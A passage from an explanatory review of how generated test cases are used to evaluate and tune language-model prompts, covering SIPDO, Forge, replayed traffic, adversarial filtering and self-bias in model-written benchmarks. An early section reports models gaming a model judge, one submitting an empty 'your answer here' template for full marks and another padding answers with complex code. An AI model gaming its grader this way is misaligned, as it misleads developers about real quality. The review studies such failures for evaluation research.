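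R-Zero's penalty on similar wording missed much of the repetition among its questions. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the reasoning that questions require, since a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can need the same calculation as one about cars and wheels. It translates each question into a short program and compares the programs, including those from earlier rounds.

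### What a generator can exploit under a model judge

Persuasive text can also lead a model judge to accept something worthless. The clearest published cases come from models trained to produce answers or ideas, but a test-case generator rewarded by a judge has the same incentive to produce such text.

*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to propose scientific ideas. A judge compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper. The model learned to submit an empty template with the words "your answer here", and the judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract and gave the submission full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the training data, then climbed to almost 1 by the eleventh. The researchers found the problem by reading outputs that had received full marks, and changed the judge.

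In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to put increasingly complicated code into its answers, which led the judge to accept wrong ones. Adding a style check stopped this. *V₁* (2026) describes another risk when the judge and generator are trained together. If the judge earns a reward for recognising bad solutions, the generator may come to write empty ones because they are easy to recognise.

In both observed cases, the reward rose but quality didn't, so a rising acceptance rate is poor evidence that a generator is improving. A developer could have a second judge assess a sample from each stage of training, without ever using its verdicts in the reward. If the first judge's acceptance rate rises and the second's doesn't, the generator is probably learning to get cases past the first judge without making them better.

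## Tuning prompts on generated failures

Many developers use models that they can't retrain, but they can rewrite a prompt in minutes. Prompt tuning on generated failures automates the rewriting. A generator writes cases that the current prompt may handle badly, and the target model answers them. Another model reads the mistakes and revises the prompt. The target model then uses the revised prompt to answer the old cases and some new ones. The loop stops when the score no longer rises or the budget runs out.

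An invalid case can do more harm here than in a test report, because the loop turns it into an instruction. Suppose the refund shop's generator miscounts and records "no" as the correct answer for a request on day 30. The target correctly answers "yes", the loop records a failure, and the rewriting model adds "The last day for a refund is day 29" to the prompt. The shop will then refuse every customer who asks on day 30. The quality of the tuned prompt therefore depends heavily on who supplies and checks the reference answers.

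### Asking the user for the answers

*Intent-based Prompt Calibration* (Levi, Brosh and Friedmann, 2024) describes an early version of the loop, built for tasks such as content moderation. The user provides a short task description and a first prompt. The generator then writes only inputs, aiming for cases near the boundary between the possible answers, and the user labels them. An analyser model receives the misclassified cases and a table of which answers the target confused, and summarises what went wrong. Another model uses this summary, along with the last few prompts and their scores, to propose a new prompt. In later rounds, the generator also receives the cases that the target misclassified under earlier prompts.

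Even an ambiguous case is useful when a user is present. If the shop's policy said only "30 days", the rewriting model would learn from the shopkeeper's answer to the day-30 request which day the shopkeeper counts from.

However, the loop has no step for checking labels. One of its instructions describes them as "absolutely correct", and another tells the prompt writer to follow the error analysis even where it seems to contradict the task. This is reasonable if the user labels carefully, but any labeling mistake would affect the prompt.

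Levi and colleagues tested the method on film reviews without real users. GPT-4 Turbo, given a long prompt full of specific preferences, supplied the labels for both tuning and testing, so the scores measure how well the loop recovers those hidden preferences. With 50 training examples, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy at spotting spoilers was 88.4%, falling to 83.3% without the generated cases and 77.8% without the analyser. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 72.6% with both, 62.6% without the generated cases and 64.3% without the analyser.

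Part of the benefit of the generated cases may come from their balance. Most real reviews contain no spoilers, but the generated reviews, like the test set, were split almost evenly between those with spoilers and those without. Tuning on an evenly split sample of real reviews would show how much the boundary cases add.

### SIPDO

SIPDO works without a user. Its generator first samples an answer, in proportion to how often each answer occurs in the real task, and then writes a question with that answer. The generator receives a few real examples, a difficulty level (usually from 1 to 10), and its earlier questions with their levels, along with an instruction to make the next question harder.

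When the target gets a question wrong, one prompt asks a model to explain the mistake, a second asks for recommendations, and a third asks for a revised prompt. The revision then has to pass two checks:

1. Local confirmation: the target must answer all the current errors correctly with the revised prompt. If any remain, the rewriting continues from the revised version.
2. Global confirmation: the target must also answer every question generated so far. Any new mistake goes back for another revision.

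The generator writes the next question only after that. For the refund shop, global confirmation would reject a prompt that fixed the day-30 case by approving every request, if the history already contained a day-31 request.

A generated question may not fit its answer, even when the answer is drawn first. Yu and colleagues publish one generated example for each of six tasks, and two of the answers are faulty. One question lists two violins, a drum, a piano, a flute and a trumpet, along with some animals, and asks how many are musical instruments. The reference answer is 4, but the correct count is 6. Another question describes the outline of an eight-sided shape and has the answer "Polygon", although the tuned prompt for that task calls such a shape an octagon. Global confirmation would keep sending these cases back until the target gave the faulty answer or the budget ran out.

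The difficulty levels may also be unreliable. In a published series of ten questions about causes, the first nine are much alike. Someone does a job that only trained or authorised people may do, the result is bad, and the question is whether that person caused it. The setting changes, from a bakery to a law firm for example, but a reader would struggle to rank the nine by difficulty.

SIPDO still did well on real benchmarks. On six reasoning tasks, its prompts averaged 89.1% with GPT-4o, compared with 89.2% for PromptAgent, a much slower method that searches for better prompts using existing data. With three other models of the same period, SIPDO was 2.1 to 3.9 points ahead of the best alternative. The smaller leads are uncertain, because two tables give different accuracies, 86.3% and 79.0%, for what looks like the same GPT-4o run on one of the tasks.

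Yu and colleagues consider the gradual rise in difficulty essential to stable improvement. Without it, the GPT-4o average fell to 73.7%, worse than the 81.5% from a prompt that simply asked for step-by-step reasoning. One failure came on a task that asks many different questions about a table of penguins, some of which add giraffes. Without the difficulty levels, the loop produced a prompt that told the target to look only at the giraffes and find the tallest, apparently because the rewriting model had copied a single generated question into the instructions. The ablation shows how badly the loop can go wrong, but other safeguards might also have prevented this. For example, the optimiser in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) is told to sort failures by type of reasoning error and never to put test inputs or their answers into the prompt.

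### Unchecked cases can be worse than none

For college-level questions, where the generator is more likely to get its facts wrong, SIPDO adds a check by three model "experts", all of whom must approve each question. Yu and colleagues removed the three voters in one experiment and the whole generator in another. Together, the results give a rare direct measure of what verification contributes to prompt tuning:

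| Version | Biology | Machine learning | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generator | 95.8% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Generated questions, no voters | 95.1% | 76.8% | 88.0% |
| Generated questions, with voters | 96.5% | 93.8% | 93.0% |

In all three subjects, tuning on unchecked questions gave a lower score than tuning without the generator. In machine learning the difference was about 15 of the 112 test questions. When voters checked the questions, tuning with the generator scored about four questions higher than tuning without it in machine learning, less than a percentage point higher in biology, and one question lower in computer science. Each version has only one score, so the small differences mean little, but the drop in machine learning is too large to put down to a few lucky answers.

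Wrong labels also do harm when a developer puts labelled examples directly into a prompt. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) found that giving 30% of the examples a random wrong label lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and giving them a plausible wrong label lowered it by 7.0. Deleting correct examples did much less harm than mislabelling them, so dropping a doubtful example is better than keeping its label. But dropping the examples whose labels differed from the model's answers didn't help, which suggests that a person should decide which ones are doubtful.

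### What SIPDO's theorem proves

Yu and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. Let ψ stand for the generator's settings and *G*(ψ) for the target's average loss on the cases it writes, on a scale from 0 to 1. A penalty *R*(ψ) measures how far the generated answers depart from the real distribution of answers, and it is zero when the two match. According to the printed objective, the generator should minimise

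*R*(ψ) + λ · *G*(ψ),

where λ sets the weight of the loss. This would reward the generator for questions that the target gets right. One of the theorem's assumptions has the generator maximise *G*(ψ) − *R*(ψ)/λ, which is the same as minimising *R*(ψ) − λ · *G*(ψ), so the plus sign in the objective should be a minus. The slip has no practical effect, because the generator in the experiments is a language model following written instructions, and neither formula adjusts it.

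The theorem states that, for a fixed prompt and with high probability,

worst error rate on generated cases ≤ average loss on real cases + *R*(ψ\*)/λ + ε + *q*.

Here ψ\* is the generator that maximises the corrected objective to within ε, and *q* allows for the limited number of real cases. If a developer already knows that the prompt works on real data, the inequality would let them conclude that it works on generated data. A developer who tunes on generated cases needs to infer instead that a prompt that works on generated data also works on real data, which the theorem doesn't show.

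Even in this direction, the result rests on assumptions that fail. One is that the generator never gets a label wrong, which the question about musical instruments contradicts. Another is that, for every prompt and every generator,

*G*(ψ) ≤ average loss on real cases + *R*(ψ)/λ.

The penalty applies only to the answers, so the generator can choose any inputs. SIPDO draws its answers from the real distribution, which makes *R* about zero. The assumption then means that the generated questions are no harder on average than real ones, although SIPDO is designed to generate harder ones.

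The refund shop is a counterexample. Suppose half of the real requests deserve a "yes", 1% of all requests fall on day 30, and the target fails on exactly those, so its real error rate is 1%. Now suppose half of the generator's cases are ordinary "no" requests and half are day-30 requests. Every label is correct and the answers are split as in real life, so the penalty is zero. The target fails 50% of these cases, but under the assumption it would fail at most 1%.

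Yu and colleagues justify the assumption with a standard result, the Donsker–Varadhan formula. That formula requires a penalty on the whole distribution of inputs and answers together, which we can call *K*, and it leaves an extra term. For a loss between 0 and 1, it gives

*G*(ψ) ≤ average loss on real cases + *K*/λ + λ/8.

In the example, *K* is ½ ln 50, or about 1.96, and the best choice of λ gives a limit of almost exactly 100%, so the corrected inequality is true but rules nothing out. The theorem's proof has another gap, because one step drops the term (*R*(ψ) − *R*(ψ\*))/λ, which is positive for any generator with a larger penalty than ψ\*.

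SIPDO also argues that its loop must stop, because accuracy on the generated set never falls and can't exceed 100%. This convergence isn't evidence that the prompt works on real data, since a prompt that listed every generated question with its answer would also reach 100%. The case for SIPDO therefore depends on its benchmark scores.

### Forge

The loop that Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, call Forge starts from real training examples and adds generated ones only when progress stalls. In each step it runs the current prompt on a small batch, and a model proposes a revision based on the mistakes. The revision survives only if it scores higher on the same batch. Forge then scores it on a fixed validation set of real examples, which never serve as material for generated cases, and finally returns the prompt with the best validation score.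 An invalid generated case can still prompt a bad revision, but that revision also has to do well on real data to be chosen. SIPDO's loop has no such step. (Picking the best of many prompts on 45 to 150 validation examples introduces some selection noise of its own.)

Forge keeps a *failure memory*, which groups mistakes by their cause. In one run, the target agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It followed five and missed a sixth because it read only the first page of results. Later it accepted only two of ten payment requests on Venmo for the same reason. A model filed both failures under "incomplete paginated search", with a general description and the two records as evidence. Generating new test cases from the description makes them less likely to be copies of the old ones with different names.

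When the validation score has not improved for 15 steps, Forge generates a batch of 10 or 25 cases, with more cases for the causes that produced more failures. It varies each failure in four ways. The table shows all four for the refund shop, where the target counts the delivery day as day 1 and so refuses day-30 requests.

| Mutation | Purpose | Refund case | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | The same correction applies in a new setting | Delivery on 1 April, request on 1 May | yes |
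| Negative | The case looks similar, but the correction doesn't apply | The customer says that today is day 31 by the shop's own count | no |
| Boundary | One change reverses the answer | Delivery on 1 March, request on 1 April | no |
| Stress | The correction applies despite distractions | A day-30 request that also gives the order and dispatch dates | yes |

Without the negative and boundary cases, the prompt might learn to approve every late request.

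A verifier then judges separately whether each case is valid and whether it is faithful, meaning that it tests the recorded weakness in the requested way. A correct question that is unrelated to the weakness would be valid but not faithful. Both the generator and the verifier can use the benchmark's own tools, such as Wikipedia search.

Forge admitted most of what it generated on the four benchmarks for which Yuan and Qian give counts:

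| Benchmark | Attempts | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 22 (73%) |
| HotPotQA (questions that need two articles) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| FiNER-139 (labelling figures in financial reports) | 100 | 93 (93%) |
| AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps) | 40 | 39 (98%) |

Of the 36 cases that Forge didn't admit, 11 failed because the output was malformed. The verifier rejected the other 25: nine as invalid, seven as unfaithful and nine as both. The invalid cases mostly had wrong answers or incomplete evidence, while the unfaithful ones had drifted from the weakness they were meant to test or used the wrong mutation.

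The verifier thus rejected only about 7% of the cases it judged, which could mean that the generator was good or that the verifier was lenient. GPT-5.5 was both generator and verifier. As verifier, it was told to reject a case only for a "concrete problem" and not to treat a lack of evidence from the tools as a fault in itself. It could also see how the generator had used its tools, which might have made the generator's reasoning more persuasive. Yuan and Qian inspected 10% of the generated cases by hand, but only to check that they didn't repeat validation or test questions, and nobody checked whether the answers were right.

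### Which parts of Forge helped

Forge raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 55.66 to 72.18, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the target. The best of three other prompt optimisers, ACE, reached 67.26. Forge came first on six of the eight benchmarks, and it also had the highest average with a smaller target model. Yuan and Qian added its parts one at a time:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
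| Original prompt | 55.66 |
| Adding prompt search on real examples | 64.17 |
| Adding cases generated from random training examples | 62.38 |
| Adding the failure memory | 68.24 |
| Adding the four mutations | 72.18 |

More than half of the total gain came from prompt search without any generated cases. Some of that may come from letting the target reason, because its built-in reasoning was switched off and the model that rewrote the prompts was instructed to leave room for visible reasoning before the answer.

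The cases generated from random examples lowered the score by 1.79 points. This difference could be due to chance, because most of the test sets have about 100 items and the runs used a single random seed. The failure memory and the mutations together added 9.80 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance and is good evidence that generated cases help more when they target observed failures.

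None of these versions leaves out the verifier, so the experiment can't show what verification contributed. SIPDO's results suggest that it could matter a great deal, at least in subjects where the generator makes many mistakes. But on the four benchmarks with reported counts, Forge's verifier accepted 234 cases and rejected only 25. Adding those 25 would have made the training data for these benchmarks, which also include the original examples, only about 4% larger, so leaving out the verifier might have had little effect on the score.

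### Reusing the generated cases

If the cases exposed real gaps in the training data, they should also help other methods. Yuan and Qian gave them to the three other prompt optimisers and to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. These are the test scores with the original training data and with Forge's cases added:

| Benchmark | MIPROv2 | ACE | GEPA | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
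| HotPotQA | 68 → 73 | 70 → 73 | 66 → 75 | 57 → 65 |
| FiNER-139 | 67 → 70 | 69 → 71 | 68 → 74 | 69 → 73 |
| LawBench (criminal charges) | 38 → 47 | 54 → 57 | 50 → 55 | 43 → 51 |

All twelve scores improved, by 2 to 9 points. The comparisons aren't independent, because they share three sets of generated cases and three test sets of 100 questions. Still, a consistent gain across such different methods makes it unlikely that the cases are useful only within Forge's own loop.

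It is less clear that the targeting caused the gain, because the augmented training sets were also larger. For HotPotQA, GRPO had 100 examples without augmentation and 180 with it. Both runs had the same number of training steps, so the model practised each question about eight times in the first run and four to five times in the second. Any 80 new questions might have helped by reducing the repetition. Yuan and Qian's experiments lack a control that adds 80 real questions, or 80 generated from random examples. They leave separating the effects of size and selection to future work.

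### A weakness or a naming convention?

One of Forge's published failures comes from a HotPotQA question about the actor who played Marty McFly in the *Back to the Future* films. The target answered "Michael J. Fox", but the benchmark's answer is "Michael Andrew Fox", and the grader allows only minor differences in formatting. Forge recorded the mistake in its memory as "noncanonical answer text".

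As Yuan and Qian summarise it, the question doesn't ask for a birth name, and most people would give the name the actor uses. The target had found the right person, so the label and the grader caused this apparent failure.

The four cases that Forge generated from it are better than the original because each question specifies which name to give, so each can be valid even though the original failure was not. The positive case asks for an actor's full biographical name (Willard Carroll Smith II). The negative case asks for the professional name of an actress born Caryn Elaine Johnson (Whoopi Goldberg). The boundary case repeats the clues about Fox but asks for the name he uses professionally, which makes "Michael J. Fox" correct. The stress case asks for Prince's exact full name and adds articles about other people called Prince.

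Tuning on this failure could produce a prompt that makes the model give the kind of name the question requests, which would help almost any user. It could also produce one that makes the model give the full name whenever the question doesn't specify, which would earn the point on the original question but annoy anyone who wanted a normal answer. The test score can't distinguish between these effects, because the test questions come from the same dataset and are marked by the same grader. Forge raised the HotPotQA score from 52 to 76, and an unknown part of that gain may come from learned naming conventions. Marking the answers from both prompts again, with well-known alternative names accepted, would show how much.

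Output format can produce the same confusion. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) describes a school arithmetic problem where the target calculated the right answer, 91, but mentioned the number 10 later in the same sentence. The grader took the last number as the answer and marked it wrong. The tuned prompt fixed this with an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end, which did not improve the target's arithmetic.

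Such a fix is worth having if the developer's software reads the last number, but tuning can make the target worse at meeting requirements that the grader doesn't check. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), the prompt told the target to output only an object in JSON, a structured format that software can read. Under the original prompt, 2.7% of answers had reasoning in front of the object. After tuning, 26% to 62% did, depending on the optimiser. The added reasoning came with higher scores on one of the tasks, but a program that accepts only JSON couldn't read any of those answers. With output limited to 200 tokens, up to 47% of the responses contained no answer that a program could extract.

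### Keeping a developer in the loop

Whether a convention matters depends on the application's purpose, which the developer usually knows better than a verifier does. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) describes a tool that has the developer decide at each step. In the paper's example, a bank's chatbot should answer only questions about finance. The generator produces a question about how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs, and the chatbot refuses to answer because it treats this as a question about employment.

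The developer marks the refusal as wrong and gives a reason, for example that questions about credit scores are always in scope. The tool then writes three similar questions, and the developer labels the chatbot's answers to them. If the chatbot fails on all three, the reason probably describes a general fault. If it doesn't, the developer can narrow the reason before it becomes a rule. Next, the tool suggests a revised prompt, which the developer can edit or reject, and runs it on every case collected so far. A model judge provisionally marks the new answers, using the developer's earlier labels as examples, and the developer can overrule it.

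Lee and Kahng first tested the method with simulated developers, each of whom applied fixed rules about which online comments to allow. On 20 real comments not used for tuning, one round raised accuracy from 40.3% to 50.2%. Without the reasons and the similar cases, accuracy rose only to 42.8%, so those two steps accounted for most of the gain. In a longer run, accuracy peaked at 59.1% after seven rounds. That is still low for a task with two possible answers, even allowing for the borderline comments among the 20.

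They then asked 16 people to write a moderation prompt in ten minutes with the tool, and another in a plain editor, where they had to invent their own test cases. With the tool, participants built larger test sets (14.2 cases on average, against 7.9), and 52% of the cases they added exposed a failure at some point, against 27% with the plain editor. Each participant then labelled 20 real posts, and the target judged the same posts using that person's prompt. Their agreement (F1 score) was 0.69 with the tool and 0.56 without it (*p* = 0.024).

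This is better evidence than a score on the generated cases, because the posts were real and the participants labelled them according to their own intentions. But the plain editor lacked both the generated cases and the suggested revisions, so the study can't separate the benefit of the cases from the benefit of having a model write the prompt. The participants also labelled the posts after tuning, so the cases they had seen might have changed their minds about what to allow.

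Some participants found it hard to label borderline comments as "correct" or "incorrect". For the refund shop, an "unclear" button would be useful, since a case the shopkeeper can't decide points to a gap in the policy. Another participant worried that people would stop thinking for themselves and leave the marking to the model judge. The developer's labels would then be no more reliable than the judge's.

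## What a score on generated tests measures

Suppose all of the refund shop's generated cases are valid, half of them are day-30 requests, and the target fails 30.5% of the set. The shop won't necessarily mishandle 30.5% of its customers' requests, because the generator determined the share of day-30 requests in the set. One valid case that the target keeps failing is enough to show that a weakness exists. To learn how common the failure is in use, or whether another model would do better, the shop has to know how its test cases relate to the requests it receives.

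### From test failures to an error rate in use

The usual correction is to weight each kind of case by its share of real requests. Suppose the target fails 60% of day-30 requests and 1% of all others, and that 2% of real requests arrive on day 30. The overall error rate is then

0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.2% + 0.98% ≈ 2.2%.

The weights have to come from a random sample of real requests. The shop can get them with little effort, since a program can read the dates and no one has to judge the answers. If 10 of 500 sampled requests fall on day 30, the 95% interval for their share is about 1.0% to 3.6%, which puts the overall error rate between 1.6% and 3.2%.

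The 1% failure rate on ordinary requests affects the overall rate almost as much as the 60% rate on boundary cases, because ordinary requests make up nearly all the traffic. If the 1% came from 2 failures in 200 requests, the true rate for ordinary requests could be from 0.1% to 3.6%, and the overall rate from 1.3% to 4.7%. A developer who tests only boundary cases will therefore know little about the overall failure rate.

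Without traffic data, the shop can say only that the error rate is between 1% and 60%. It is better to report the two failure rates separately than to average them over an arbitrary mix. Even a rough limit on the mix can help. If the shop is sure that day-30 requests make up less than 5% of the total, the error rate is below 4%.

Unknown weights can also make it impossible to choose between two prompts. Suppose a second prompt fails on only 10% of day-30 requests but on 2% of the others. It is the better prompt only if day-30 requests make up more than about 1.96% of traffic, and a sample of 500 requests is too small to determine whether they do.

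Reweighting also works only if the generated day-30 cases resemble real ones. A search that follows earlier failures will increasingly produce the hardest day-30 requests, making the 60% too high. If the shop kept only the cases the target failed, the failure rate would be 100% for every kind of request, and reweighting could not correct it. The safest approach is to use the search to discover that day 30 is a problem, then measure the failure rate on real day-30 requests, or on new ones written without regard to whether the target fails them.

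### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around real conversations that its existing models had not yet handled well. In the safety documentation for GPT-5.5, it likewise warns that the error rates it reports on these benchmarks are "not representative of average production traffic".

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compared hard prompts of this kind with a random sample of real traffic. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A model judge then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers later compared the predicted rates with the rates after release.

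The hard prompts were real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. In the 13 comparisons where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hard prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in 7, about what chance would give, while the replayed conversations did so in 12. Williams and colleagues also tried to convert the hard-prompt scores into actual rates, using the relationship between the two for earlier models, but for GPT-5.4 the replay still gave the better estimate in six of nine categories.

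For GPT-5.4, replaying predicted rates no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the replay software and the real product.

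Outside researchers rarely have access to real traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were typically off by a factor of about three. Errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, which is scarce in WildChat.

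Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find rare failures. If a failure occurs in 0.003% of conversations, it takes a random sample of about 100,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. A targeted search could produce dozens of examples with much less sampling, but it couldn't be used to estimate how often the failure occurs.

### Cases chosen because one model failed them

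A test set built from one model's failures is also biased against that model when it is compared with another. Suppose models A and B each fail 10% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. A developer tries 1,000 requests on A and keeps the 100 that it fails. B will answer about 90 of those correctly, so A scores 0% and B scores about 90%, although they are equally good. If the developer had selected requests that B failed instead, the scores would be reversed.

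Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models of the time. They used one model at a time to remove the easy examples from four existing test sets, then scored all 18 on what was left. No model rose in the ranking when its own pretrained version had done the filtering, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places.

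The ranking also changed among models that were not used for the filtering. On one test with three possible answers, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score 33%. With so many models in such a narrow range, a few lucky answers can move one of them several places. The remaining examples were also those on which human annotators had agreed least, so some of the ranking depended on disputed labels.

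Many benchmark builders now select tasks with a panel of models instead of a single one. BigCodeBench-Hard, for example, keeps programming tasks that fewer than half of its panel can solve. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that under a rule like this, a panel member's own vote can never raise its score if the benchmark uses the same answers for voting and scoring. The vote matters only when the other members leave a task exactly on the threshold. In that case, the task stays and counts against the member if the member fails it, and is removed along with the member's correct answer if the member solves it.

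Li estimated the penalty by drawing random panels from models with recorded results. Under BigCodeBench-Hard's voting rule, a member of an eight-model panel scored 4.07 percentage points lower than it would have if an outside model had taken its place. With 96 models on the panel, the penalty was 0.39 points. Under the rule used for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the penalty fell from 6.48 points with eight models to 1.03 with 64.

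Asking the same questions again reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. In a panel of eight, members lost 4.05 points when Li scored them on the answers used in the vote, and 1.24 points when Li scored them on separate answers to a differently formatted prompt. Related models also lost points, even though they had no vote. When half of an eight-model panel came from one line of models, other models in that line scored about 0.66 points lower than with a panel that had only one member from the line.

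MMLU-Pro shows how much a filter can change a ranking. Four of the eight models that filtered its questions were from the Llama-2 family. Li compared descendants of Llama-2-7b with unrelated models on the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, and 315 of 770 pairs changed order relative to the full set of MMLU questions. Random subsets of similar difficulty changed the order of 34 to 44 pairs. Among unrelated models that scored clearly above guessing, only 3 of 241 pairs changed order, about what chance would produce. People also reviewed the questions after the models filtered them, so the filter may not account for all of the changes.

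Selection doesn't always make a ranking unstable. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a generated benchmark that keeps only questions whose score for eliciting bias is above a threshold. Raising the threshold from 1.25 to 3 barely changed the ranking of models. But every version of the benchmark came from the same search, so this check can't show whether a different search would change the ranking.

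### Making the comparison fairer

A large panel from many model lines spreads the penalty across more models, and a benchmark can report panel members separately from other models. Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark of questions that people find easy, used panels of only five and seven models. A panel doesn't help much when a developer is choosing between two models and has searched for the weaknesses of only one.

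In that situation, the developer can use the failures to define a kind of case, then score both models on new examples of it. For the refund shop, these would be fresh day-30 requests, all kept in the test however the models answer. The score then no longer depends on particular cases that were selected because A happened to fail them. But the test still focuses on day 30 because A failed there, and nobody has looked for the dates or policies that confuse B.

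The developer therefore needs to search both models for weaknesses, using the same generator, starting material and budget, and to score both on new cases from each search. Suppose A fails 40% of the new cases based on its own weaknesses and 15% of those based on B's, while B fails 15% of the first set and 40% of the second. The search of A alone would make A look much worse, but the two searches together show no difference between the models. If the results were less symmetrical, the developer would still need to know how often customers send each kind of request to choose the better model for the shop.

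### When a model writes its own test

A test can also favour a model because that model wrote it. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of writing a test from that of grading it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of several languages, and then all three translated every text. In one version an independent program scored the translations, and in the other the model that had written the texts scored them.

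Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. Rank 1 is the best of three, so a negative number means that the model does better on its own test. These are the averages for translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish:

| The model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
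| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Writes the texts and grades the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When the three models both generated the test texts and graded the translations, each ranked itself first. Grading made the bias worse for all three, but the effects of generating and grading don't simply add up. When GPT-4.1 graded translations of texts that people had written, its self-bias was −0.44, stronger than when it both generated and graded.

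The bias probably arises because models write repetitively in languages they know poorly, and a model seems to translate its own odd phrasing better than its rivals do. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition. Keeping only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the bias that came from writing them for all three models. Self-bias was small for translation from English, which the models write well. On open-ended questions in English and Korean, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still placed itself about 0.2 ranks too high.

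For questions with definite answers, wrong reference answers are the main problem. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divide a model's accuracy on a test by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on a human-made one. It averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If a model was average on the human-made test, and the group scored 50% on the model's own test, a bias of 0.103 would mean the model scored about 55% on its own test.

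To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time. These are the resulting biases:

| What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Questions, with another model rewording and answering them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| New wording for human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The reference answers matter most because a model that wrote them tends to repeat its mistakes when it takes the test, and the grader then marks those mistakes correct.

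Silencer reduces self-bias by combining tests from several generators. The generators share their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and reconsider each reference answer after seeing the others' answers. Silencer then merges the tests, giving more weight to those whose scores agree with scores on the merged set. Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

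Most of the reduction in bias came from merging the tests. In mathematics, changing individual questions and answers lowered the bias only from 0.121 to 0.100, and merging the tests with equal weights then lowered it to 0.022. This makes sense because a model that contributes one-seventh of the questions has the advantage of answering its own questions on only one-seventh of the test.

The merged tests still contained many errors. Yuan and colleagues used a model to check the mathematics answers, and by that check label correctness rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. Errors that affect all models about equally may not change their ranking, so a test can be good enough for comparing models even when a developer can't trust any single apparent failure on it.

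Search systems show a similar difference between scores and rankings. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) used 82 search queries, of which people wrote 51, GPT-4 wrote 18 and an older model, T5, wrote 13. People and GPT-4 both judged how relevant the retrieved passages were, and the paper estimated how the judge affected two measures of search quality, NDCG and MAP, which both run from 0 to 1.

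Using GPT-4 as the judge raised the scores of traditional systems by an estimated 0.207 in NDCG and 0.069 in MAP. These estimates also depend on features such as query length, so they aren't simple averages. Systems built on GPT models gained a further 0.032 in MAP, but their extra gain in NDCG could be due to chance. The order of the systems changed less than their scores, with moderate to high agreement between the rankings, but the evidence comes from a single collection.

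### When generated and human-made tests agree

Generated tests seem to work best for comparing versions of a system that use the same language model. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested systems that look up passages in a set of documents and have a language model answer from them. For each of four document collections, they used about 100 questions from people and 100 from GPT-4o.

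When van Elburg and colleagues varied how many passages the system looked up, the two sets of questions mostly ranked the versions alike. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, averaged 0.84 on one measure of answer quality and 0.67 on two others. When they varied the language model, the rankings often disagreed and were sometimes partly reversed. They suggest that the generated questions and answers favoured some models' style, which would affect all versions equally if they shared a model. But with only four or five systems per ranking, swapping one pair changes τ considerably.

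Even the first comparison had an exception, since τ averaged only 0.08 on a measure of whether the system put the most useful passages first. One passage was usually enough to answer a generated question, while people's questions often required several. A developer who relied on the generated questions could have concluded that the system needed to look up only one passage.

*STELLAR-E* (Sordo, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models' absolute scores on Mintaka, a set of factual questions written by people, with their scores on questions generated to match it in English and Italian. A model judge scored the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much weaker Llama 2 Chat 13B. Scores were higher on the generated questions by an average of 5.7% of the ten-point scale, and the differences ranged from 0.7% to 10.9%. Without extra steps to make the generated questions harder and more varied, Gemini's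 score in English was 12.6% higher than on Mintaka.

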